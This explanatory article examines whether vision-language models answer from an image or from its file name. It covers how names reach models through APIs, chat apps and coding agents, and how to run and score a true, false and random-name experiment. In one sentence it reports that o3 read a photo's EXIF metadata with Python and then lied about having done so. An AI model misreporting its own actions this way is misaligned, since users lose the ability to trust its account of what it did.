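# Do multimodal models answer from the image or from its file name?

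## What is filename priming, and how is it tested?

Filename priming occurs when the file name sent with an image changes a model's answer, even though the image stays the same. The models in question are vision-language models, also called multimodal models, which take images and text together and answer in text. A name such as "golden_retriever.jpg" can suggest an answer, right or wrong, regardless of what the picture shows. Few studies have measured this effect directly, so most of what researchers know comes from experiments with other kinds of text or with extra images.

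Suppose someone sends a model the same photograph of a cat three times, as "cat.jpg", "dog.jpg" and "x7f3q.jpg", and asks each time what animal it shows. If the model answers "cat" every time, the name made no visible difference, either because the model relied on the picture or because it never received the name. If the answers are "cat", "dog" and "cat", the model could recognise the animal when the name was meaningless, but the false name overrode the picture. This is the clearest case of filename priming. If the answers are "cat", "dog" and "I can't tell", the model probably could not recognise the animal and took its answer from the name whenever the name included an animal. If the model answers "fox" for "dog.jpg" but gets the other two right, the false name changed its answer, even though the model didn't repeat the name.

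The answer to "cat.jpg" is the same in all of these cases, so a test that uses only accurate file names cannot show whether a model used the image or the name. A single photograph is also weak evidence, because many models generate text partly at random and can answer the same request differently, and "cat" is a fair guess for any pet photo. Testers therefore repeat the comparison over many images and count the results.

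### How a model takes in a picture and a name

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text represented as numbers, and produces its answer one token at a time. To make it handle pictures, engineers add a vision encoder, a second network that turns an image into tokens the language model can use. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. A linear projection then converts the remaining 256 sets of numbers to the width the language model uses, and they enter the prompt as visual tokens. The sizes differ from model to model. In a worked example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 1024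 × 1024 pixel image makes 1,024 patches and counts as 1,229 tokens.

Text takes a shorter route: a tokenizer splits it into pieces and looks up the numbers for each. The usual next step, as *LatentLens* (2026) describes it, is to join the two series end to end, so that the language model reads visual and text tokens as a single sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes the result as a probability:

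p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Here v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the text tokens. The probability of each text token depends on the picture and on all the text before it. If the model receives the file name, it is ordinary text among those earlier tokens, and nothing in the formula distinguishes it from the question. Prompts, visual tokens and metadata (data stored alongside the picture, such as when and where it was taken) can all enter the context and shift the output.

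Some models use cross-attention instead. The text keeps its own sequence, and extra layers let each text position draw on the visual tokens. The file name is still in the text next to the question, so it can influence the answer in these models too.

In the usual form of both designs, the encoder processes only pixels. Renaming the photograph therefore leaves the visual tokens unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the text or from chance. Even a name as short as "dog.jpg" can influence the answer. It adds only a few tokens to the hundreds that represent the picture, but a model learns in training how much weight to give each token, and the number of tokens does not determine that weight.

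### Leakage, shortcuts and priming

A file name cue is information in an image's file name or folder path that points to an answer, right or wrong. A true cue in a test creates *label leakage*: the model can get the correct answer without using the evidence the test is meant to measure. *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection* (2026) describes a precaution against this in a benchmark where models had to find fast radio bursts, brief flashes of radio energy from space, in plots of telescope signals. A file, folder or title containing "FRB", "RFI" (radio-frequency interference) or "NOISE" would have let a model answer without using the plot, so the experimenters used names such as "sample_000000.png" and kept the true labels in a separate list. This precaution is evidence that researchers recognise the risk, but it does not measure how large the effect is.

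Information can reveal an image's label even when it seems unrelated to it. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, ran simple classifiers on information about breast scans that should have had no diagnostic content. In their local copy of one public dataset, the dimensions of the image file alone perfectly separated the normal scans from the suspicious ones. In part of another dataset, the serial number in the patient identifier predicted malignancy with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers learned these connections from labelled examples, which a vision-language model does not have when it is given a single numbered scan. A filename like "cat.jpg" is a more immediate leak, because the model has already learned what the word means.

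"Leakage" also commonly refers to test images that were already in a model's training data, as in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025). Changing the file names doesn't fix this, so a model might pass a test with random names because it has memorized the images.

A *shortcut* is a cue that makes it possible to answer test questions correctly without the skill the test should measure. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to read numbers and do sums, tapping out the answers with its hoof. Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% when nobody present knew it. Hans was reacting to a slight movement of the questioner's head.

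In machine learning, this kind of behaviour is also named after Clever Hans, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts it as reliance on a shortcut. In one of the best-known examples, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. Cutting the tag out of those pictures weakened the decision considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This was an older kind of classifier, not a vision-language model, and the tag was part of the picture. But a test of file names works the same way, by changing the cue while leaving the object alone and checking whether the answer changes.

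The term *priming* comes from psychology, where it means that exposure to one stimulus changes the response to a later one. For example, people who have just read "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* counts this kind of word priming among the robust findings, although it reports two failed attempts to replicate a goal-priming effect. A later, much larger study, *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2026), found word priming in data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages, with some variation between languages.

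Language-model researchers borrowed the term "priming" for a shift in a model's output caused by earlier input. Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, illustrate it with the unfinished sentence "I work for". Putting the word "iPhone" in front raises the probability that the next word is "Apple" from 0.03 to 0.85. The prime can also be a picture. Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, showed models images of kind or aggressive behaviour before the models chose whether to cooperate in a game. Most of them cooperated less after the aggressive images.

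A closer parallel to file names comes from *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026), which used pictures that support two readings. The word "Easter" pushed models towards seeing a rabbit, and writing "not Easter" did not reverse the effect. This is priming in something like the psychologist's sense, because "Easter" is only associated with rabbits. The name "cat.jpg" states the answer outright, so a model that repeats it may simply be reading a label. The term "filename priming" covers both cases because the test records only whether the answer changed.

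Yoshida and colleagues suggest that models may share some aspects of human cognitive mechanisms. A changed answer is weak evidence for this, because any system that computes its output from everything in its input can change its answer when part of that input changes. "Priming" in models is best understood as a description of behaviour that doesn't imply a human-like process.

Leakage and priming can also occur separately. If a photo of a cat is named "cat.jpg", the name leaks the label, but it does not change the answer of a model that would have recognised the cat anyway. Naming the photo "dog.jpg" does not leak the correct answer, but it can still prime the model.

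### The four conditions

A full test keeps the image and the question fixed and varies only the name. For the photograph of the cat, the conditions look like this:

| Condition | Name sent | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True name | cat.jpg | Random name | How much a correct label in the name helps |
| False name | dog.jpg | Random name | How far a wrong label pulls the answer away from the picture |
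| Random name | x7f3q.jpg | No name | What the mere presence of a name does |
| No name | none | – | The starting point: picture and question only |

A rise in accuracy under true names may not mean that the model is seeing better. An experiment with marks inside images shows why. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, about the colours of polygons in 100 scenes. It got 50 right without marks, 91 when marks pointed to the correct option, and 4 when they pointed to a wrong one, although the polygons and their colours stayed the same. The researchers note that a helpful mark can supply the answer, so the gain doesn't prove better visual reasoning.

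A false file name conflicts with the image, which psychologists of perception call a cue conflict. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this method to models by giving them two cues to the same quantity that disagree slightly, then working out from the answer how much weight each cue had. "Cat" against "dog" is a cruder conflict, because no answer lies halfway between them. A single trial shows only which cue the model followed, so the balance between the cues has to be measured as a rate over many images. That balance also depends on the images. In all six models in the study, the weight on the image rose with the weight that an ideal observer, who trusts each cue according to its reliability, would have given it. A follow rate (the share of images with a false name for which the model gives the label in that name) measured on sharp, easy photographs may therefore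 be too low for blurred ones.

A random name such as "x7f3q.jpg" contains no label, but it is still extra text, so using one is different from giving no name. It lengthens the prompt and indicates that the picture came from a file, and the model may interpret it as meaningful. If testers compared a false name such as "dog.jpg" only with no name, they could not tell whether the word "dog" had changed the answer or whether any name would have.

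A neutral baseline matters because adding even a meaningless image can change a model's accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues gave models text questions that needed no picture, and added a guiding image, a misleading one, an unrelated one or visual noise. They used noise as the baseline to separate the effect of an image's content from the effect of having any image at all. When models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, Llama-3.2 fell from 92.1% correct with text alone to 83.6% with a noise image, while mPLUG-Owl3 rose from 86.1% to 92.0%. Averaged over all models and tasks, the change was only about half a percentage point, because increases and decreases cancelled out. The effect of a misleading image, measured from the noise baseline, also varied widely, with mPLUG-Owl3 losing about 9 points and Phi-3.5 about 75.

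Ong's game gave a similar result. Pixtral-12B, an open model from 2024, refused to cooperate in 74 of 200 rounds when it saw no image. The average rose to about 147 with aggressive images and about 126 with kind ones, so most of the increase came with any image at all. We can't assume that a random file name has an effect that large, but a test of filename priming has to be able to detect one.

Random file names must be unrelated to the images' labels. Numbered files, for example, are safe only if their order is unrelated to the classes, as the patient identifiers in Toufah and colleagues' mammograms show.

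### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of file names tend to run together whether the name arrives, whether it changes the answer, and whether following it is a mistake.

The software around a model determines what the model receives, so a file name shown on screen may never reach the model. Even then, the name can affect what the user sees. For example, in *Query*, a thread on the forum of the nature-recording site iNaturalist, a user asked whether the site's image recognition takes account of file names such as "TexasBluebonnet.jpg". Another user replied that the upload page does try to match the file name to a species, but separately from the image recognition. This is an anecdote, and the recogniser is not a vision-language model.

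When a model does receive the file name, only a comparison between conditions can show whether the name changes its answer. A model that remarks on a dog mentioned in the file name has clearly received the name, but it might have given the same answer without it.

Whether the model was wrong to follow the file name depends on the task. In a test of vision, a model shown a cat fails if it copies its answer from "dog.jpg", and a correct answer copied from "cat.jpg" should not count. But if someone wants help sorting family photographs and one dark, blurred picture is named "our_cat_asleep.jpg", the name may be the best evidence available, and a sensible person would use it too.

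## Does the file name reach the model at all?

Whether the file name reaches the model depends on the software between the user and the model. An operating system stores a file's name in the folder listing, separately from the file's contents, so a program that reads a photo and sends its contents doesn't send the name unless it adds it. A phone writes the time, and often the GPS position, into the photo file itself as EXIF metadata, which travels with the contents until a program removes or ignores it. A photo can therefore lose its name but keep its location, or the reverse.

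### Images sent through an API

Developers reach a model through an API, an interface that takes requests from their programs. A request is a list of parts, some text and some images. In the simplest method, the program converts the image file to base64, an encoding that writes any data as ordinary characters, and puts the result in an image part. In the examples in Anthropic's *Vision* and Google's *Image understanding*, that part holds the data and its type (such as "image/png") but no name. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, sends pasted images in a similar form. The service decodes the characters back into a picture, so the model never reads them as text. With this method, the model receives the file name only if the developer also writes it in a text part.

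The makers' statements mostly agree with this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, as of September 2026, states that the model "doesn't process original file names or metadata", and OpenAI repeats this in its guide for developers. As of November 2026, Anthropic tells developers that Claude does not "parse or receive any metadata" from images. That statement doesn't mention file names, but the image part in Anthropic's examples has no field for one.

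A request to Gemini can include an optional display name for an image, which Google's *Blob* defines as "a label or filename to distinguish blobs" (a blob is a piece of image, audio or video data). Calls to Gemini use this name only when the developer has switched on tools that run on Google's servers: code execution, Google Search, or URL context, which reads web pages. The same rule applies to images that a request refers to by their cloud storage address. The reference for Google's Java library adds that the "Gemini API" does not support the field, so the rule presumably concerns Gemini on Google's cloud platform. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the name becomes text in the prompt or only labels the file for the tools. Even so, it is the clearest statement from a model maker that the same image can go to the same model with or without its name, depending on the settings.

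The answer is less clear for images sent by web address, because the address often ends in a file name. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept an image's address in place of its bytes, and Anthropic's sample address ends in "vision-example.jpg". The company's server downloads the picture, and the model most likely receives only the pixels, as it does with base64. This is an inference, because OpenAI's statement is about "original file names", which may not include addresses. Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, accepts only base64 images, so users can't send an image by address there. An address or file name typed into the question is ordinary text that the model receives in full, so asking "What bird is in kingfisher.jpg?" gives away the answer however the image is sent.

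A developer can also upload a file once and refer to it afterwards by an ID, in which case the company does receive the file name. Anthropic's sample code sends the name "vision-example.jpg" with the file's bytes during the upload, but the later request to the model contains only the ID. One of Google's upload examples also sets a display name. In the forum thread *Cannot Access Filename of Uploaded Video in Google AI Studio*, MaxNewman asked how to recover a video's original name and was told that the Gemini API doesn't store file names and issues a unique name of its own. In another thread, *When processing video is the metadata used?*, Gemini 1.5 had correctly placed a user's video in Norway without any obvious signs to go on, and a reply said the model used only what was visible in the video. Forum answers carry less weight than documentation, and both of these are about video.

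Even the contents of a field called "filename" may not reach the model. OpenAI's API has a separate input type for documents, and *Class ResponseInputFile*, part of a reference for developers, defines its filename field as "The name of the file to be sent to the model". This could mean that the model receives the name, or only the file. In *Input_file unreliable on inlined (data:) content (post 2026-02 update)*, a developer attached the first line of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as "document.txt" and asked GPT-5.2 whether it could see document.txt. The model replied that it could see only some pasted text. When the developer attached two files and asked for the contents of one by name, the model could only guess from the text which was which. Yet the API rejected the request when the developer left out the name. A second user found that the model did not seem to receive a usable name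 whether the file came as inline data or by ID. These tests used text files, so they are not direct evidence about images, but they suggest that a service can require a name and then not pass it to the model.

### Why ChatGPT could read a date from a file name

OpenAI's FAQ is about ChatGPT, so it appears to rule out file names there too. But transcripts that a user posted online in spring 2025 suggest that file names did reach the model. The user sent five landscape photos to OpenAI's o3, each with the unfinished message "This picture was taken". For a snowy mountainside near Reno, o3 cited the "file-name timestamp" in "20211231_152323.jpg" and dated the photo to 31 December 2021, at about 3:23 p.m. For a photo of a storm cloud, its displayed reasoning mentioned a file name that suggested 21 May 2021 at 5:49 p.m. In a third chat, o3 referred to a "time-stamp" in late June but didn't indicate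 whether it came from a file name or from metadata.

This is direct but anecdotal evidence on file names. It comes from a handful of chats, and the user was studying how readily o3 guessed locations, not whether the names changed its answers. Many phones name photos in exactly this format, so a model could invent a plausible name. But the user hadn't typed the names and took the reply about Reno to be describing the real one, so the name most likely reached the model. In TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT*, the writer noticed that a beach photo's file name contained location information only after an accurate guess about the photo.

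OpenAI's statement and the transcripts can both be right if "the model" in the statement means only the vision encoder, which never receives the file name. But the ChatGPT application builds a prompt from the user's message, its own instructions and the results of tools, and any of these can contain the name as text. This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI's FAQ doesn't distinguish between the encoder and the application. ChatGPT may also have changed between spring 2025 and September 2026.

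The way ChatGPT's tools handle files makes it plausible that the file name reaches the model. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, describes o3 running Python code to print the size of a photo he had uploaded and crop the area around a car's licence plate. Code needs a path to open a file, so if o3 opened the photo from disk, something had to supply that path. A forum thread, *Filenames in code interpreter's assistant api*, shows how custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves, received this information. For each uploaded file, the application added a line to the context with the file's ID and its location, for example "/mnt/data/streaming_helper.py", which included the original file name.

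According to the same thread, OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for developers, kept files in the same folder but under their IDs, and the model had no way to find out what the user had called them. When asked to list the uploads, it repeated the ID as the "Original Name". The examples were code and data files, not photographs, but they show that OpenAI treated file names in opposite ways in two of its products.

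Current OpenAI tools still work on files this way. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, files in the model's input go automatically to a container, an isolated virtual machine, where GPT-6 Astra can crop, zoom and rotate images with Python. OpenAI also lists a path for every file in a container. Neither description specifies whether the path keeps the original file name, so a developer who turns on this tool can't assume that the name is hidden from the model.

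Tools also give the model access to metadata, if the application hasn't removed it. Willison passes on a report that o3 read a photo's EXIF fields with Python and then lied about it, and in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* mentions a test in which o3 read fake GPS coordinates and rejected them. But a user who posted *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* found that the copy of a PNG image inside the chat had lost its C2PA record, a signed note of how the image was made, and seemed to contain only a header, the pixel data and an end marker. The reports may differ because ChatGPT changed or because it treats PNG files and camera photos differently.

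Chat applications can also give the model the user's location. Willison gave the same photo to the Gemini app, which mentioned that his "current location context" was El Granada, the Californian town where he had taken it. When he sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API, the model confidently picked the wrong place, a restaurant in Cayucos. He later found that ChatGPT had his rough location too, although o3 also gave convincing answers for photos taken far from California, in Madagascar and Buenos Aires. A correct answer in a chat application is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can see than the same answer to a bare API request.

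Claude's chat application may similarly provide images in two ways. According to copies of its instructions that circulate online, every uploaded file has a path on a computer that Claude can use, and some images also appear directly in the conversation.

### Agents that open files, and programs that label them

A coding agent is a model that works on files by calling tools, and it usually has an image's path before it has the image. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, views images with a tool call that Willison (2026) gives as "Read /path/to/image". The model writes the path itself, so the file name becomes part of its context. Users of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can include a file by typing @ and its path in the prompt, according to Google's *File management with Gemini CLI*. According to Google's *Multi File Read Tool (read_many_files)*, the agent's tool for reading several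 files at once returns an image only if the request specifies its name or extension. The request therefore includes the file name if it asks for "dog.png", but may not if it asks for every PNG file.

Programs differ more in how they treat an image that the user attaches to a message. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to label every inserted image as a pasted image. Irwin's *Include paths when including image mentions* changed this so that an image from disk appears in the message as a link to its file, with the full path, while an image from the clipboard has no path. Such a link can give the model the file name, so the same photograph could arrive with a name if the user adds it from a folder and without one if the user copies and pastes the picture itself.

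OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, labels each attached image with a number, which doesn't hint at what the image shows. A January 2026 change, *Label attached images so agent can understand in-message labels*, wraps each image in text tags with a name such as "Image #1" so that the model can match the image to a mention of it in the message. According to charley-oai, who described the change, the agent would overlook attached images and try to open them with a file-viewing tool. If Codex fails to read a local image, however, it substitutes an error message that includes the image's path.

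Anthropic recommends similar labels ("Image 1:", "Image 2:") when a request contains several pictures. Apple's *Attachment* describes how developers can give an image their own text label. Either practice is harmless in a test of vision unless the developer takes the label from the file name. The model doesn't necessarily receive a path that appears in a developer's code. GitHub, for example, lets programs built on its Copilot assistant attach an image by path, but the software then reads the file and converts it to base64.

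Test harnesses, the programs that load test items and build the requests, can add names by the same kind of shortcut. A script in *ChatGPT Vision vs GPT-4 vision*, for example, prompts a model to describe a picture and adds a line stating that the user uploaded it, with the image's path filled in automatically. The script's author advises changing or omitting that line in real use. If a tester keeps the line and sorts the images into folders by class, a path such as "test/cat/0012.jpg" contains the label even though the file name is only a number. This is the easiest route to check, because the tester can print the finished prompt and read it.

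### When other software uses the name

A file name can also affect the result without reaching the model. iNaturalist's upload page, for example, matches file names to species names, often with "rather amusing" results, according to a reply in *Query*. Someone who uploads "TexasBluebonnet.jpg" and sees the right species appear could easily think that image recognition identified it, when the match came from a text search. A researcher who compared true, false and random file names but recorded only what the site displayed could even conclude that the names had primed a recogniser that never received them.

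Other image services ignore the file name. Sightengine's *Do you use image metadata to moderate images?* states that calling a picture "safe.jpg" or "nsfw.jpg" does not change its moderation results, because the service uses only the pixel values. This is the company's description of its own product, but a customer could check it by renaming a few files.

### The nonsense-name test

Since documentation can be incomplete and applications change, the practical way to find out whether names arrive is to ask the model for one that it could not guess:

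1. Copy an ordinary photo and name it with at least ten random letters, such as "qzvkamwtbe.jpg". The letters must not appear in the picture or anywhere else in the conversation.
2. Start a fresh session with memory switched off, attach the photo by the route in question, and ask for its exact file name. Tell the model that it may answer that it did not receive one.
3. Repeat this in new sessions, with a new name each time.

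A random ten-letter file name makes a good test. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, so a model that returns the right one has almost certainly received it. Names like "IMG_4821.jpg" are much less useful, since a model that knows the pattern has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the digits. A name like "cat.jpg" is also a poor choice because the model could guess it from the picture. The question should also not contain the name. If GPT-5.2 had said yes to the developer who asked it about "document.txt", it could have been echoing the question.

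A correct reply proves that the name was available in that session, but it may not have been in the prompt from the start. An agent with access to the file might list the folder because the tester asked for the name, and never do so when someone asks what the picture shows. If the application displays tool calls, the tester can check whether the agent looked up the name. The tester can also repeat the test with the tools switched off, provided that this doesn't also change what the application puts in the prompt.

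A wrong answer or a denial is much weaker evidence. The model may have received the name but not report it, because it was instructed not to reveal parts of the prompt or has learned to reply that it can't see file names. It may also miscopy a string of random letters, or fail to use a tool that would have found the name. Models are also unreliable when describing their own inputs. At the start of Willison's session, o3 wrote that it couldn't see images and would rely on metadata, and it gave the resolution as 1024 × 768, but its code later printed a different size. But if the wrong name is a file ID, the application has probably renamed the upload.

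Repetition helps with only some of these problems. If the name reaches the model and the model reports it correctly in a share r of sessions, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for r = 0.5 and ten sessions is about one in a thousand. But if the model never reports file names, r is zero and further sessions add nothing. An alternative is to show the model ten nonsense names, including the real one in a random position, and ask which belongs to the image. Five correct choices in five fresh sessions would happen by chance once in 100,000 tries. Failure on this test is also inconclusive. Only the complete input that the model received could prove that the name was absent, and users of a commercial service rarely get to see it.

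## How do answers change when the same image gets a true, a false or a random name?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given vision-language models the same images under true, false and random file names and counted how often the answers change, though a small test in a code repository could easily have gone unnoticed. The direct evidence is a few informal trials, most of them on a single photo. However, researchers could test file names with little change to the methods they use for other cues.

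### How to run the experiment

In this paired design, the tester gives the model every image under all four conditions, so each image serves as its own comparison. If one set of photos had true names and another had false names, a difference in scores could mean that one set was harder.

1. Choose a few hundred images, each with one correct label that people have checked. Leave out pictures with signs, captions or watermarks that identify the object.
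2. Assign each image a false label, and fix all the labels before any model sees an image. Each label should appear about as often in false names as in true ones. Otherwise a model that tends to answer "dog" whatever the picture shows could appear to be following the names.
3. Make copies of each file that differ only in their names, and remove the metadata. The names should share one pattern and one extension, and each image should get its own random name.
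4. Fix the model version, the question, the settings and the place in the prompt where the name appears. For the no-name condition, remove the whole line that contains the name.
5. Send each copy in a fresh session, with memory and web search switched off, and shuffle the order of the requests.
6. Repeat the requests several times, and score the answers without knowing which condition they came from.

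The labels need checking because a wrong one can reverse the meaning of a result. If a dataset labels a photo of a wolf "dog" and the tester gives it the supposedly false name "wolf.jpg", a model that correctly answers "wolf" will count as having followed the name. Standard datasets carry this risk. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, 2026) attributes much of these models' reported weakness at classification to wrong labels and flawed test procedures. When annotators reviewed difficult images with the help of a model's predictions, they confirmed or used the prediction in about half the cases.

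Fresh sessions matter because the model's earlier answer about "cat.jpg" may influence its answer when the same photo returns as "dog.jpg" in the same conversation. The wording of the question matters too, because a tester who changes it between conditions could mistake its effect for an effect of the names. In the transcripts in which o3 read dates from file names, it guessed the location of three of the five photos when the message was "This picture was taken". Another user got the same result with that message, but when the message was "Here is a picture", o3 did not guess any locations.

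Five runs of 200 images under four conditions take 4,000 requests. Setting the model to always choose the most probable token reduces variation between runs, although commercial services can still answer identical requests differently. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used this setting for their coloured polygons but didn't repeat their runs, so their margins of error cover the choice of scenes but not variation between runs. Five answers about one photo are repeated measurements of the same image, so the tester should combine them, for example by majority vote, before counting.

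Scoring is harder when the model answers freely than when it chooses from a list, because someone must decide whether "tabby" counts as "cat". *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tested 40 models on photos of objects with misleading words on stickers, asking "What object is this? Answer in one or two words." An answer was accepted if it matched the label after the text was tidied up, or if a separate language model judged that it named the right object. In a check of 300 answers, the judge's decision matched the one reached by reading the label and answer 95% of the time. A test of file names would need to compare each answer with both the correct label and the false one.

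### Measuring the effect

Call the number of images N. For image i, let yᵢ be the correct label, fᵢ the label in the false name, and aᵢ(c) the model's answer under condition c. Accuracy under a condition is the share of images that the model gets right:

A(c) = (number of images with aᵢ(c) = yᵢ) / N

Four measures follow from this:

- Accuracy gain under true names = A(true) − A(random)
- Accuracy loss under false names = A(random) − A(false)
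- Follow rate = (number of images with aᵢ(false) = fᵢ) / N
- Switch rate = (number with aᵢ(random) = yᵢ and aᵢ(false) = fᵢ) / (number with aᵢ(random) = yᵢ)

The follow rate covers all images, while the switch rate covers only those the model recognised under a random name. The difference A(random) − A(none) measures the effect of adding a meaningless name.

The following example is invented. A model sees 200 images and gets 160 right under random names, 192 under true names and 100 under false names. This table compares its answers under random and false names:

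| Under the random name | Right under the false name | Gives the false name's label | Wrong in another way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 96 | 60 | 4 | 160 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 16 | 200 |

Accuracy is 80% with random names, 96% with true names and 50% with false names. The follow rate is 42% (84/200), and the switch rate is 37.5% (60/160).

True names had less room than false ones to change this model's accuracy. The model was already right on 80% of the images, so true names could add at most 20 points, and they added 16. False names could have taken away as much as 80. The results therefore don't show that false names affect the model about twice as much as true ones. A true name can also do harm. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), which tested models with true, false and irrelevant text beside images, reports that even true text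 interfered with the answers of three models. In a test of file names, such interference would appear as a negative gain from true names.

#### Answers that match the name by chance

The model may have given some of the 84 answers that match the false name without being influenced by that name. Suppose it also gave the false label to 8 of these images when they had random names, perhaps because it mistakes wolves for dogs and the wolf photos were falsely named "dog.jpg". Subtracting these 8 leaves 76 of 200, a corrected follow rate of 38%.

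The correction can change the interpretation as well as the number. After it, the model seems about as likely to follow a false name whether or not it had recognised the picture. Before the correction, it gave the name's label for 24 of the 40 images it had got wrong (60%), against 37.5% of those it had got right. But all 8 of the earlier matches are among those 40, because a false label is always a wrong answer. Subtracting them leaves 16 of 40, or 40%.

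The switch rate needs a different check because an image counts as recognised if the model got it right under one random name. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses that turn out wrong the next time, whatever the file name. To measure this, the tester can give every image a second random name. If 6 of the 160 correct answers become wrong under the second name, about 6 of the 64 that became wrong under false names probably did so by chance too.

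Published figures for other kinds of text have the same problem. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) took 348 medical cases that GPT-4V had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from an imaginary colleague. The model adopted the suggestion in 68% of cases, stayed right in 27% and made a different mistake in about 5%. The 68% is a switch rate for text in the prompt, but it compares those answers with answers to the image alone, not to the image with neutral text. Chance could explain some of the changes, but hardly most of them, because nearly all the new mistakes matched the suggestion.

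Counting all changed answers would not show whether models were following a cue or just becoming unstable. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports an experiment in which 13 models labelled phrases as figurative or literal, with an instruction to ignore any picture. A picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown, so the pictures changed answers without consistently moving them toward that meaning. File names might do the same, which is why the follow rate counts only answers that match the name.

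#### Could the loss be chance?

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the images on which the model went from right to wrong (a loss) or from wrong to right (a gain). The example has 64 losses (60 images that switched to the name's label and 4 that went wrong in another way) and 4 gains. If false names did no more harm than random ones, each of these 68 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about six in a quadrillion.

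McNemar's test shows that the loss is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the loss. A standard calculation for paired results gives a 95% margin of about 7 points, so the true loss would be between 23 and 37 points for images of this kind. McNemar's test also leaves out the 24 images on which the model was wrong both times and gave the name's label under the false name. To test directly whether the model follows the file name, the tester can apply the same method to the number of images that got the false label only under the false name and the number that got it only under the random name.

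Detecting a small effect takes more images. Even if no wrong answers become right, at least six right answers must become wrong to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. A false name that made only 2% of right answers wrong would change about three in 160, so a test of this size would probably miss the effect. A null result on 20 photos would be very weak evidence that names have no effect.

#### Why the baseline is a random name

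*Shift-Reliance Alignment* used a different control. It compared error rates on the same photo with either the misleading word or the true label pasted onto it. Since both versions contain a word in the same style, subtracting one error rate from the other removes the effect of merely adding text. But the difference combines the harm of a false label with the help of a true one. In the invented example, the error rate is 50% under false names and 4% under true ones. The 46-point difference doesn't show that 30 points come from the false names and 16 from the true ones. Measuring the error rate under a random name as well separates the two effects.

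A neutral baseline also shows whether the model can do the task at all. Posit, a company that makes data analysis software, tested whether models describe a plot as it is or as they expect it to be. In one condition, the models plotted well-known datasets, such as one on diamonds, that Posit had secretly altered. On simple comparison plots with generic names such as "df", "x" and "y", Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. These high scores make it unlikely that failures on the altered datasets come from a general inability to read plots. Like a file name, a familiar dataset name can suggest what the picture should show, but here the expectation also depends on what the model already knows about the data.

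Switch rates are hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers only the images it recognised. Rahimiakbar and colleagues kept only the polygon scenes that a model had answered correctly without a cue, which left 50 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 18 for Gemma3-4B. The 18 scenes that the weaker model recognised may be the easiest ones. Testers can reduce this problem by also reporting the switch rate on images that every model recognised.

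### Direct tests of file names

The closest thing to a direct experiment is a forum post, *ChatGPT Vision vs GPT-4 vision*, about one photo of a church tower. A user uploaded the photo of the Martinitoren, a landmark in Groningen, the Netherlands, to ChatGPT and asked what was in it. ChatGPT identified the tower. When he sent the same photo and question through the API to gpt-4-vision-preview, an early OpenAI vision model, it described the scene only as a European square with a historic church tower. Another user pointed out that the file was called "Martinitoren-Groningen-Martini-Hotel.jpg" and suggested that ChatGPT had access to the name.

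That user then tried three versions of the request through the API, each asking for a description of "where and what the image depicts". When the request included a line saying that the user had uploaded the file under its original name, the model identified the Martinitoren in Groningen. Without that line, it described a bell tower in a square, possibly in the Netherlands, and cited a sign with the name "Hooghoudt". When the line gave the false name "Big-ben-tower-london.jpg", the model first said that the image did not show Big Ben, then described a square in a European city without identifying the tower.

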